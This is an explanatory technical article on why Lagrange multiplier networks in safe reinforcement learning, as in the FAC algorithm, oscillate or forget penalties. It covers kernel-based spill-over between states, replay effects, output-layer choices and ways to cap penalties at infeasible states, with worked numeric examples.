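# Training Lagrange multiplier networks in safe reinforcement learning: why they become unstable and how to stabilise them

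## What a multiplier network is and how it is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a robot should walk fast but stay under a speed limit, and a car should reach its destination without hitting anything. Researchers often impose the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent does harm, and adjusting the weight of that penalty during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, a term from constrained optimisation.

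A Lagrange multiplier network, or multiplier network, is a neural network that gives every state its own penalty weight. For example, it can penalise risk heavily when a car is closing on an obstacle and not at all when the road is empty. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trained such a network in an algorithm called FAC. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) later applied the idea to motion planning for self-driving cars. Multiplier networks are difficult to train because they change while the agent's behaviour is also changing, and the penalties often swing between too low and too high.

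### Policy, reward, cost and critic

At each time step, the agent is in a state s (for example, a car's speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead) and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward and, in safe reinforcement learning, also a cost. The cost is a number that measures harm, such as 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for any other. The policy π maps states to actions and, in current work, is nearly always a neural network.

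Rewards and costs matter as totals over time. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, once for every step into the future. Costs also have a discounted sum. Nobody can observe these sums in advance, so training relies on critics, networks that predict the discounted sum that will follow a given state and action under the current policy. A reward critic predicts return and a cost critic predicts future cost. Methods that train a policy together with critics are called actor-critic methods. Many of them also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, cost, next state), and draw random batches from it so that each transition can be used in many updates.

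### One constraint on the average

The standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected discounted cost J_c(π) is at most a threshold d. Both expectations average over all the states in which an episode may start.

The threshold d usually corresponds to a plainer requirement. Ma and colleagues wanted an agent to take dangerous actions on at most 10% of steps. If such actions cost 1 each and occur evenly over time, a policy at exactly that rate accumulates a discounted cost of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so they set d = 10.

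The Lagrangian method adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty. The policy is trained to maximise J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier and J_c(π) − d is the violation, which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint and negative when it has slack. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ as the penalty for breaking the constraint. For a fixed λ, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. Much of the method's appeal is that any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve it.

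That leaves the choice of λ. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight benchmark tasks, and found that the best value depends strongly on the task. Most practitioners therefore let training set it, through the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α × violation)

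where α is a step size. This is dual ascent. The multiplier rises in proportion to the violation and falls when there is slack, and the max keeps it from going negative, which would amount to paying the agent for harm. The safe-reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe uses this rule, and the documentation page OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate may cost reward, while a small one may leave the constraint broken.

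### One constraint for every state

A policy can meet a limit on average cost while exceeding that limit from some states. Suppose episodes start equally often in a quiet state and in a dangerous one, and the limit is 10. A policy with an expected cost of 2 from the quiet state and 18 from the dangerous one meets the average constraint exactly. In a navigation task, Ma and colleagues similarly found that under a scalar multiplier (a single weight shared by all states), the average cost met the limit while about half the states in a batch exceeded it.

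A state-wise constraint closes this loophole. In FAC's version, the expected discounted cost from state s, written v_c(s), must satisfy v_c(s) ≤ d at every possible starting state from which some policy can achieve it. States from which no policy can achieve it are called infeasible. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car that can decelerate by at most 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so a car 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed will hit it under any policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an agent can satisfy its constraint now and still have no way of satisfying it later.

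State-wise constraints vary in strictness. FAC bounds a discounted sum, so with d = 10 it still allows some dangerous actions from every state. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) bounds the worst violation at any point on the future trajectory, which rules out even a single violation. The multiplier works the same way in both cases, and only the quantity counted as the violation differs.

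When every starting state is feasible, requiring the constraint to hold in each state cannot raise the best attainable return. A policy that meets the constraint in each state also meets it on average, so the state-wise problem chooses from a smaller set of policies. Ma and colleagues state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the optimal return under state-wise constraints is at least as high as under the average constraint. In this case, that can be true only if the two returns are equal. If a state-wise method earns more reward in an experiment, the more likely explanation is that it trained better.

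### From a multiplier per state to a network

In constrained optimisation, each constraint has its own multiplier because constraints differ in how much of the objective must be given up to satisfy them. One constraint per state therefore means one multiplier per state, which is a function λ(s). *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers the obvious shortcut of summing the violations over all states and applying a single multiplier to the total. Violations then have the same weight in every state, which tends to be too high where there is no danger, making the policy overly cautious, and too low near hazards.

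A table of multipliers would be enough for a few hundred discrete states. But speed and distance are continuous, so there are infinitely many states, and an agent will almost never visit exactly the same one twice. A table entry might never receive a second update. A neural network λ_w(s) with a finite set of weights w avoids this problem by producing a multiplier for any state, including states not visited in training. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same reason for using what it calls "neural multipliers".

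Ideally, the Lagrangian would then sum λ(s) × violation(s) over all feasible states, but the sum has infinitely many terms and nobody knows in advance which states are feasible. Ma and colleagues replace it with an average over the distribution of starting states. They argue that this multiplies each state's constraint by the probability of starting there, and that multiplying a constraint by a positive number does not change which policies satisfy it. States with zero starting probability drop out of the average, so the method guarantees nothing about them.

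Gradient ascent on this averaged Lagrangian gives the network's update:

w ← w + α E[violation(s) × ∇_w λ_w(s)]

The gradient ∇_w λ_w(s) is how fast the output at s changes with each weight. The update moves the weights to raise λ_w(s) at states that violate the constraint and to lower it at states with slack. For a table with one weight per state, the gradient would be 1 for that state's entry and 0 for all others. The rule would then be the scalar update applied to each state separately, with a step size proportional to how often the state occurs. In a network, each weight affects the multiplier at many states, so the updates are not separate. The network update also lacks the scalar rule's max(0, ·), so the output layer has to keep the multiplier non-negative.

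### One training cycle of FAC

FAC builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. In each cycle, the agent acts in the environment and adds the resulting transitions to a replay buffer that holds up to 500,000 of them. The algorithm then takes a series of gradient steps, each on a batch of 256 transitions from the buffer.

1. The critics come first. For the cost critic Q_c the loss is the average of

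   ½ (Q_c(s, a) − [c + γ Q̄_c(s′, a′)])²

   where c is the cost in the transition, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the current policy takes there. Q̄_c is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and it keeps the target from moving with every step. In words, the predicted cost from here should equal the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction from the next state. FAC also has two reward critics, which train on soft actor-critic's usual loss.

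2. The policy then takes a gradient step to reduce the average of

   κ log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ_w(s) (Q_c(s, a) − d)

   where κ sets the size of the randomness bonus. The middle term favours actions with a high predicted return. The last one discourages actions with a high predicted cost, by an amount that depends on the state. During this step λ_w(s) stays fixed.

3. The multiplier network takes a gradient step to increase the average of

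   λ_w(s) (Q_c(s, a) − d)

   with the policy and critics fixed. This is the policy's loss again, minus the terms in which w does not appear. The policy descends on the shared expression and the multiplier network ascends on it.

The critics update at every gradient step, the policy less often, and the multiplier network least often. Ma and colleagues also hold the multiplier back at the start of training, until the predicted cost nears the threshold.

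The multiplier is updated using a predicted violation, Q_c(s, a) − d, so any error in the cost critic passes into λ and then into the policy. The theory averages over starting states, but the algorithm averages over the states in the replay buffer. States the agent has visited often, perhaps under much older policies, therefore influence the multiplier network more than rarely visited states, which may well include dangerous ones.

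### What the value of the multiplier means

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints, require that λ(s) × violation(s) = 0 at every feasible state once training has reached the solution. This requirement, called complementary slackness, means that a state cannot have both a positive multiplier and unused slack. Ma and colleagues combine it with the behaviour of dual ascent to interpret λ(s) in three cases.

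- A zero multiplier marks a state where the constraint has no effect. The car is far from the obstacle, and the policy that maximises reward is already safe.
- With a finite, positive multiplier, the predicted cost sits exactly at the threshold. The policy could earn more by taking more risk, and λ(s) is the price that just cancels the gain.
- An unbounded multiplier marks an infeasible state. The violation there is positive under every policy, so each step of dual ascent raises λ(s) again and nothing ever brings it down.

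Complementary slackness covers only the zero and finite cases. The unbounded case follows from the update rule, because an infeasible state has no solution at which the conditions could hold. In practice, a program must use a finite number to represent infinity. Ma and colleagues used 2 in their navigation tasks, after comparing the typical gradient sizes of return and cost. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* also treats any multiplier above a set threshold as infinite.

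On this reading, a trained multiplier network also indicates which states are dangerous. A cost critic can show that the current policy violates the constraint from a given state, but not whether a better policy could satisfy it. The multiplier can, in principle, distinguish these two cases. This argument assumes strong duality, meaning that the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value, and it applies only at the end of training. Before then, a large λ(s) may just mean that the policy has not yet learned to handle that state.

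### A one-parameter example

A problem small enough for pencil and paper already shows the basic behaviour. Let the policy consist of a single number θ, and

minimise ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1.

The best choice is θ = 2 without the constraint and θ = 1 with it. The Lagrangian is ½(θ − 2)² + λ(θ − 1). For a fixed multiplier λ, setting the derivative in θ to zero gives the minimiser θ = 2 − λ. The violation at that point is θ − 1 = 1 − λ, which is zero at λ = 1, so the solution is θ = 1, λ = 1.

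Small changes to this example produce the other two cases. If the limit were θ ≤ 3, the unconstrained optimum θ = 2 would satisfy it and λ would be 0. If the limit stayed at 1 but the hardware could not bring θ below 1.5, the violation would always be at least 0.5, so each update would add at least α/2 to λ, which would grow without bound.

We run dual ascent on the original problem from θ = 2 and λ = 0, with α = 0.5. Each round updates θ, then λ. In one version, θ moves directly to its minimiser, 2 − λ. In the other, it takes a single gradient step of size 0.5, which is closer to how a policy network is trained.

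| Round | θ, exact minimiser | λ | θ, one gradient step | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

With exact minimisation, λ rises towards 1 without exceeding it. With single gradient steps, θ lags behind, and λ keeps rising while the constraint is violated. By the time θ reaches the limit, λ is about 1.18. The excess makes θ overshoot to 0.89, well inside the safe region, before λ has fallen far enough for θ to rise again. Both versions eventually settle.

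Oscillation is a general property of the Lagrangian method. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr and shows that the gradient updates to the policy and the multiplier together follow the equation of a damped, driven oscillator. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it starts to fall only after the cost drops below its limit. In one of the paper's robot tasks, which used a scalar multiplier, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

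A multiplier network trained by the same kind of ascent has the same problem. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated, and they leave both issues to future work.

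## How an update at one state changes the penalty at others

A multiplier network computes the penalty at every state from the same weights, so an update that raises the penalty at one state also changes it at others, including states that were not in the batch. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why multiplier networks oscillate more than scalar multipliers.

### The function-space step

Gradient ascent changes the weights w, but the policy only ever uses the outputs λ(s). The function-space step is the change in those outputs that results from one change of the weights. As before, the weight update is

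Δw = α E over s′ of [violation(s′) × ∇λ(s′)]

where s′ runs over the states in the batch. If the weights change only a little, the output at a state s changes by about ∇λ(s) · Δw, which adds up each weight's change multiplied by its effect on λ(s). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

Δλ(s) ≈ α E over s′ of [k(s, s′) × violation(s′)], with k(s, s′) = ∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′).

The function k, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a violation at s′ changes the penalty at s. If the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, k is large and positive. If no weight affects both outputs, k is zero. For a table of separate multipliers, k is 1 for a state with itself and 0 for any two different states, so the update reduces to ordinary dual ascent.

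Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, made the same calculation for Q-networks, the critics that predict return. With finitely many states, their result carries over to multipliers as

Δλ ≈ α K D v

where K is the matrix of all the values k(s, s′), D is a diagonal matrix of how often each state occurs in the replay buffer, and v is the list of violations. Exact dual ascent would be Δλ = αv. The network's step differs from it because K mixes the states and D weights them by frequency. A state that is missing from the data has a zero in D, so its own violation has no influence and its penalty moves only because of other states.

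The formula is an approximation for one small step, and k changes during training. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained a small network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and added up the first-order predictions for every step. At small learning rates, the sum stayed very close to the real network's output, while a single approximation around the initial weights was worse by orders of magnitude. The formula is therefore a good guide to the next update, but holding k fixed makes it a poor guide to a whole training run.

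### A safe state next to a dangerous one

Suppose state A is safe, with a violation of −0.2, and state B is infeasible, with a violation of +1 under any policy. Suppose also that k is 1 for each state with itself and 0.5 between the two, and that α is set so that each state in the batch contributes k × violation.

| Change in the penalty | at A (safe) | at B (infeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate multipliers | −0.2 | +1.0 |
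| Network, A and B in the batch | −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 | 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 |
| Network, only A in the batch | −0.2 | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 |

In the second row, A's penalty rises although its constraint has slack. The policy will become too cautious at A because of a danger that exists only at B. In the third row, B is no longer in the batch and its penalty falls, although B is as dangerous as before.

This spill-over is also the reason for using a network. If A were a dangerous state that the agent had not yet visited, the rise of 0.5 caused by B would be a useful first guess. Spill-over causes trouble when the network represents two states similarly but they need very different penalties, which often happens at the edge of a hazard.

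A value network has some protection against updates at other states because it trains towards a target. If an update elsewhere pushes its prediction at A too high, the error at A grows and the next visit to A corrects it more strongly. A multiplier network trained by dual ascent lacks this protection, because its training signal at A is the violation, which does not depend directly on λ(A). The violation stays at −0.2 whether the penalty there is 0 or 50, until the policy responds by becoming more cautious.

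Even then, the correction is limited, because costs are not negative and so the violation can never fall below −d, where d is the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use d = 0.1 by default. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and γ = 0.99, the violation can then range from −0.1 to 99.9. Updates at a safe state can therefore lower its penalty only weakly, while updates at a dangerous neighbour can raise it sharply. If the neighbour is infeasible, its updates never stop pushing the penalty up, which is one reason to cap the network's output.

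### Forgetting when the agent stops visiting a state

How often each state occurs matters as much as k. Suppose B makes up a share p of the batch and A makes up the rest. The penalty at A then changes in proportion to −0.2(1 − p) + 0.5p. It should fall, and does so only if p is below 2/7 (about 29%). The penalty at B changes in proportion to p − 0.1(1 − p). It should rise, and does so only if p is above 1/11 (about 9%). Both penalties therefore move in the right direction only if p is between about 9% and 29%.

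A single training run can easily cross the whole range. Early on, the agent blunders into B often and the network over-penalises A. As the policy improves, the agent avoids B, p falls, and the slack at A starts to wear away the penalty at B. At 0.1 per update, 20 updates without B would remove a penalty of 2, the value that Ma and colleagues treated as infinite in their navigation tasks. (This assumes that k stays the same. The output layer that keeps λ non-negative also changes k, and weakens the effect as A's own penalty approaches zero.)

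The lost penalty at B does no damage while the agent stays away. When exploration or a policy change brings the agent back, the policy trains there with too small a penalty, and violations can return until the multiplier rises again. This could produce a cycle separate from the one caused by lag.

A replay buffer helps because old visits to B stay in the data after the agent has stopped going there. The algorithm also recomputes the violation at those states with the current policy and cost critic, so the signal is not simply an old one. But the protection is partial:

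- The share of B still falls as new transitions come in. In FAC's buffer of 500,000 transitions, the penalty at B would start to fall once fewer than about 45,000 of them came from B.
- The buffer eventually discards old data. Zhang and colleagues train for 4 million steps with room for 2 million transitions, so dangerous states that the agent met only in the first half are gone by the end.
- Rare states are missing from many batches. A state that makes up 0.1% of the buffer appears in fewer than one in four batches of 256.
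- States that the agent never visited were never in the buffer. Achiam and colleagues list the resulting errors as a separate way for value learning to fail, since generalisation alone sets the values of such states.

Replay also does not stop updates at B from raising the penalty at A. Keeping more samples of B in the buffer preserves B's penalty but raises A's further. Oversampling dangerous states to prevent forgetting is therefore likely to make the policy more cautious in nearby safe states.

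### Input scaling, network size and Adam

The values of k depend on ordinary design choices, including the units of the inputs. Achiam and colleagues show that for a linear model, k is the dot product of the two states' input features, so the effect is easy to work out by hand.

At 20 m/s, the braking car from the earlier example is safe 100 metres from an obstacle (state A) but not at 30 metres (state B). If the model's features are a constant 1, the speed and the distance, then A is (1, 20, 100) and B is (1, 20, 30), which gives k(A, A) = 10,401, k(B, B) = 1,301 and k(A, B) = 3,401. With violations of −0.2 at A and +1 at B, the penalty rises by 1,321 units at A and 621 at B, so it rises about twice as much at the safe state as at the dangerous one.

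Standardising the inputs, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, removes the spill-over in this example. If the average speed is 20 m/s, and distances centre on 65 metres with a spread of 35, A becomes (1, 0, 1) and B becomes (1, 0, −1). Then k is 2 for each state with itself and 0 between them, so the penalty falls at A and rises at B. Real data will not cancel so neatly, but the example is a good reason to standardise inputs before trying anything more elaborate. It also shows that overlapping features distort the step even in a linear model, so the network's nonlinearity, which Zhang and colleagues blame, is not the only cause.

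Large inputs can also harm a deep network by saturating its units, so that their output hardly changes with the input. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that large offsets added to the observations saturated the network's tanh units in a simulated running task. The rank of the kernel matrix in that task depended mostly on these offsets. Rank is the number of independent ways an update can move the outputs, so when it is low, the outputs at many states can only rise and fall together.

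The usual architecture makes the penalties at different states move together to some extent. The output unit has a bias, a constant that it adds for every state. Before any output activation, the bias has a gradient of 1 everywhere, so it adds 1 to k for every pair of states. The bias therefore updates like a scalar multiplier, rising with the average violation and raising the penalty at every state. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, the output weights applied to them also contribute zero or a positive amount to every k.

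Achiam and colleagues computed k for newly initialised Q-networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Wider networks had larger diagonal values, k(s, s). The ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal values increased with depth but showed no clear relation to width. ReLU networks commonly had the highest ratios, and networks with sine activations had low ones.

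In these measurements, widening a network mainly makes each step larger, as a higher learning rate would. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, offer some support. When they enlarged the networks of PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, by factors of 2 to 16, performance dropped sharply. Dividing the learning rate by the square root of the factor restored part of the lost performance. The same rule would halve the learning rate for a multiplier network four times as wide, but nobody seems to have tested it on multiplier networks.

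Adam, the most common optimiser, changes the kernel again by dividing each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. Jeffares and colleagues show that this rescales each weight's contribution to k, so weights with small gradients count for more than they would under plain gradient ascent. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Adam behaves early in training much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient.

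This makes forgetting worse. Under plain ascent, a slack of 0.02 at A reduces B's penalty ten times more slowly than a slack of 0.2 does. Under Adam, both reduce it at roughly the same speed once the large gradients from B have faded from the running average. Adam's momentum counteracts forgetting for a while because it mixes past gradients into each step. With the usual setting of 0.9, B's last gradient still has about half its weight after seven updates.

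The two-state sums are also no longer exact with Adam. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) proves that very wide networks trained with Adam can still follow a kernel, but the kernel is nonlinear, so you can't just add the effects of different states.

### Interference measured in value networks

Researchers have measured spill-over many times in value and policy networks, calling it "interference" or "churn". *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example very close to the forgetting problem. An agent learned to cross a room from one corner to the other. A third of the way through training, the researchers moved it to a second room where the best route was the reverse. The agent always knew which room it was in, so it could have learned both routes. A deep Q-network nevertheless lost its ability in the first room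 completely, while a linear model with separate features for each room kept it.

Liu and colleagues also trained 720 agents on two standard control problems, varying the buffer size, the size of the hidden layers and other settings. They defined interference as an increase in the network's average squared error after an update. Half of the agents used target networks (slowly updated copies, as in FAC), and in this half interference correlated strongly with drops in performance. Most agents without target networks were too unstable for a useful comparison. Agents with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference. Making the batches 10 to 40 times larger did little to reduce interference and in two cases increased it, which suggests that sampling more of the replay buffer at each step does not solve the problem. The correlations do not prove that interference caused the drops, and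 Liu and colleagues accept that other factors contributed.

Churn is the change in a network's output at states outside the batch. Tang and Berseth found it in all four algorithms they checked for it, including soft actor-critic, which FAC builds on. They cite Schaul and colleagues (2022), who found that a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in a replay buffer. To reduce churn, they add a term to the loss that penalises changes in the output on a separate batch. With PPO networks four times wider than normal, this raised the final return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to 4,900. In soft actor-critic and a related algorithm, reducing churn in the policy often helped, but reducing it in the critic helped only slightly.

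Churn can also grow during training. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that face changing tasks and found that churn got worse as the kernel matrix gradually lost rank. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) found that updates to the last layer caused significantly more interference than updates to the inner layers, even after the last layer's learning rate was lowered.

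A literature search found no comparable measurement for a multiplier network. The results may not carry over, because the training signal is different even though the architectures are often identical. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) found in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that value networks trained towards their own later predictions tend to end up with low interference and to generalise too little, while supervised learning seems to have the opposite effect. Dual ascent uses neither training method, so interference in a multiplier network could be weaker or stronger than in the critic trained alongside it.

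Less interference does not always improve performance. Achiam and colleagues found that sine activations brought the changes in a critic's output closer to the intended changes than ReLU did, but agents using sine generally performed worse. The researchers had not retuned the other settings for sine, which may explain part of the difference.

### Evidence from multiplier networks

Zhang and colleagues name two causes for the extra instability of multiplier networks. First, generalisation wrongly raises the penalty in safe regions near hazards. Second, when the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network loses valid penalties for states that are still dangerous. The second and third rows of the two-state table show these effects. The calculation proves that both can happen, but its numbers are invented. Zhang and colleagues argue for both causes in their introduction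 but measure neither.

Their experiments do show that a plain multiplier network is unstable. They trained one by gradient ascent, as in FAC, and compared it with their own method, which adds a quadratic penalty and replaces ascent with regression to a target. Across eight tasks with five random seeds each, the plain network's cost and return oscillated strongly. The lag between multiplier and policy also causes oscillation, so we cannot tell from these curves how much of it comes from spill-over.

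The most direct evidence comes from heat maps that plot the trained network's penalty at every position in an arena, for an agent moving at a given velocity. In the first task, the agent has to reach a target without touching obstacles. The plain network separated obstacles from free space poorly even at low speed, and at high speed its penalty was high almost everywhere. With Zhang and colleagues' method, the penalty rose with speed around the obstacles, because a faster agent needs more distance to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster agent leaves sooner.

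In the second task, the agent circles inside a bounded area. With the paper's method, the penalty was symmetric for an agent at rest. For an agent moving east, it shifted to the right-hand side and was highest at the lower right, where the eastward motion and the anticlockwise turn together carry the agent towards the boundary. The plain network's penalty did not show this pattern.

The kernel formula gives a uniformly high penalty when k is large between most pairs of states and some violations never go away. This result therefore fits the first cause well, but there are other possible explanations. The agent rarely reached extreme speeds in training, so the network was extrapolating there, and the cost critic may also have been wrong at those speeds. The two methods also produced different policies, so their violations and data differed. The maps provide no evidence of forgetting, which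 would make penalties too low at dangerous states. They show only the end of training, when the plain network's penalties were too high. Detecting forgetting would require maps from several points in the same run.

Plain ascent sometimes produces a penalty that varies sensibly between states. Ma and colleagues followed an FAC agent, trained with the same kind of update, through one episode in each of two navigation tasks. In one task, the multiplier exceeded 2 while a moving block was in the agent's way, dropped quickly once the block had moved on, and reached zero as the agent approached its goal. However, Ma and colleagues selected the episodes, and an episode covers only states that the trained policy visits, where the network had the most data. The heat maps also cover states that the agent hardly ever reached, where k has the most influence on the penalty.

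## Choosing the output layer and a cap for infeasible states

The output layer of a multiplier network turns a raw number into a penalty. The choice of layer determines how fast the penalty can change and whether it has an upper limit. The limit matters most in infeasible states, where no finite penalty is correct.

### Why the penalty keeps rising

If each state has its own multiplier, dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier of an infeasible state, because the violation there is always positive. With a step size of 0.01 and a violation of 1, a million updates would add 10,000 to the multiplier. This holds less exactly for a network, because updates at other states also change its output. Slack in the constraint at similar states may keep the multiplier finite, but its value then depends on how often each state appears in the batch, not on how large a penalty is needed to train the policy.

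Infeasible states can make up a large part of the training data. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, but sampled its starting height uniformly from 0.25 to 1.75. A third of the episodes therefore began with a violation that no policy could undo.

The threshold d also determines which states are infeasible. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, one unavoidable unsafe step within the next 229 steps makes a state infeasible. With FAC's d = 10, it takes at least 11 such steps.

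The penalty can still grow without limit in an infeasible state when regression replaces ascent. The dual target, max(λ + ρ × violation, 0), is above the current penalty λ whenever the violation is positive, so in an infeasible state it rises each time the network reaches it. Zhang and colleagues cap ρ at 5, which limits the gap between the target and the current penalty but not the penalty itself. They argue that a neural network over a bounded set of states is itself bounded. This is true for any fixed weights, but the weights can keep growing. Their convergence proof also relies on a finite optimal multiplier, which an infeasible state does not have.

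High penalties distort policy training. Suppose a batch has 256 states, the cost gradient has size 1 at each, and the penalty is 1 at 253 of them and 100 at the other three. The gradient magnitudes sum to 253 + 300 = 553, and the three states supply about 54% of that. Much of each update then goes toward states that the policy cannot make safe. Adam also shrinks the other states' contribution to the update, because it divides by the gradient size, which the three states roughly double.

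The gradient also becomes noisier. If a batch contains three such states on average, about 5% of batches will have none and about 8% will have six or more. The sum is 256 in a batch with none and 850 in a batch with six.

Some extra weight on infeasible states is useful because the policy should still choose the least harmful action there. If the reward and cost gradients are similar in size, a multiplier of 100 already reduces the reward's share of the loss gradient to about 1%. Raising the multiplier to 1,000 would hardly change the preferred action, but it would multiply the state's effect on the shared policy weights by ten.

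### How the output layer changes the step

The output layer converts the network's raw output z into the penalty λ. A small change in z changes λ by about that change times the slope dλ/dz. The slope enters the function-space step twice, once when the gradient passes back through the layer and once when the layer converts the new z into a new λ. The effect of a state's own violation on its penalty is therefore proportional to the square of the slope.

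The usual choice is softplus, λ = ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large z. Its slope is 1 − e^(−λ). The table compares the squared slope of softplus with that of three other layers, with the sigmoid capped at 100.

| Output layer | Slope | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.69 | λ = 50 | λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus | 1 − e^(−λ) | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
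| Exponential | λ | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| Scaled sigmoid | λ(1 − λ/100) | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 625 | 0.98 |

A linear output layer has the same slope everywhere, but its output can go negative, which rewards the agent for harm. ReLU prevents this by replacing negative values with zero, but its slope there is also zero. Once the raw output for a state is negative, updates at that state can no longer raise its penalty, however dangerous the state becomes. Only updates at other states can.

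Softplus always has a nonzero gradient, but its output changes very slowly near zero. Suppose a violation of 1 moves a linear output by 0.01 per update. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.69 then takes 68 updates with a linear layer and about 10,300 with softplus. A state that was safe for a long time may therefore be slow to regain a penalty after the policy changes. Adam removes much of this delay if penalties are small everywhere, but helps less when a few states with high penalties dominate the gradient.

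A sharper softplus reduces the delay. The function λ = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β has slope 1 − e^(−βλ), so raising β from 1 to 10 makes the squared slope at λ = 0.01 about 90 times larger. When λ is large, the function behaves like ordinary softplus.

An exponential layer has the opposite problem at high penalties, because each rise makes the next one bigger. With the same settings and a constant violation of 1, a penalty that starts at 1 goes to infinity after a little over 100 updates, so an infeasible state would ruin the training run almost at once.

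The scaled sigmoid, λ = λ_max/(1 + e^(−z)), has a built-in cap, but λ changes at very uneven speeds across its range. With a cap of 100, the squared slope is about 640 times smaller at λ = 99 than at λ = 50, and at λ = 99.9 it is only 0.01. A learning rate low enough for the middle of the range will therefore be far too low near the cap, which is where infeasible states push the penalty.

This makes the penalty slow to come down, because the sigmoid limits its size but not the time it takes to fall. Suppose a violation of 1 pushes a state's penalty up from 50 for 1,000 updates, and the state then becomes safe with a slack of 0.1. The penalty retraces the same path at a tenth of the speed, so it needs 10,000 updates to get back to 50.

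Changing the cap also changes the effective learning rate. The sigmoid's maximum slope is λ_max/4, so doubling the cap quadruples the largest squared slope. The cap also affects the starting value. A raw output of zero gives half the cap, or 50 in this example, compared with 0.69 for softplus. Setting the output bias to −5 would lower the sigmoid's starting value to about 0.67.

### Four ways to cap the penalty

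To cap a scalar multiplier, the program can simply replace any value above the limit with the limit after each update. A multiplier network stores weights instead of penalties, so there is no single number to overwrite. The usual substitutes behave quite differently from one another. The comparison below is based on how each one works, not on an experiment.

The most obvious substitute is to clamp the penalty inside the multiplier's loss, using min(λ(s), λ_max) × violation(s). Above the cap, the clamped value is constant and has no gradient, so violations at a state no longer raise its penalty. But slack at that state can't lower the penalty either, so the penalty stays where it is until updates at other states happen to lower it.

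Some programs might instead clip only the value that the policy uses and leave the multiplier's loss unchanged. That value then stays at or below the cap, but the raw output keeps rising, which control engineers call wind-up. If the cap is 50, the raw value has reached 500, and the state then becomes safe, a fall of 0.02 per update would leave the clipped value at 50 for (500 − 50)/0.02 = 22,500 updates. With one multiplier update every 12 gradient steps, as in FAC's navigation tasks, that is 270,000 gradient steps.

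The value can rise much faster than it falls. If a slack of 0.1 lowers it by 0.02 per update, a violation of 1 raises it by 0.2, so it climbs from 50 to 500 in only 2,250 updates.

Wind-up mainly harms feasible states that look infeasible for a while, because their penalties grow large and then take a long time to fall. Early in training, an unskilled policy may violate the constraint almost everywhere. An inaccurate cost critic can also make feasible states look infeasible. Wind-up does little harm in a truly infeasible state, where the penalty should stay high.

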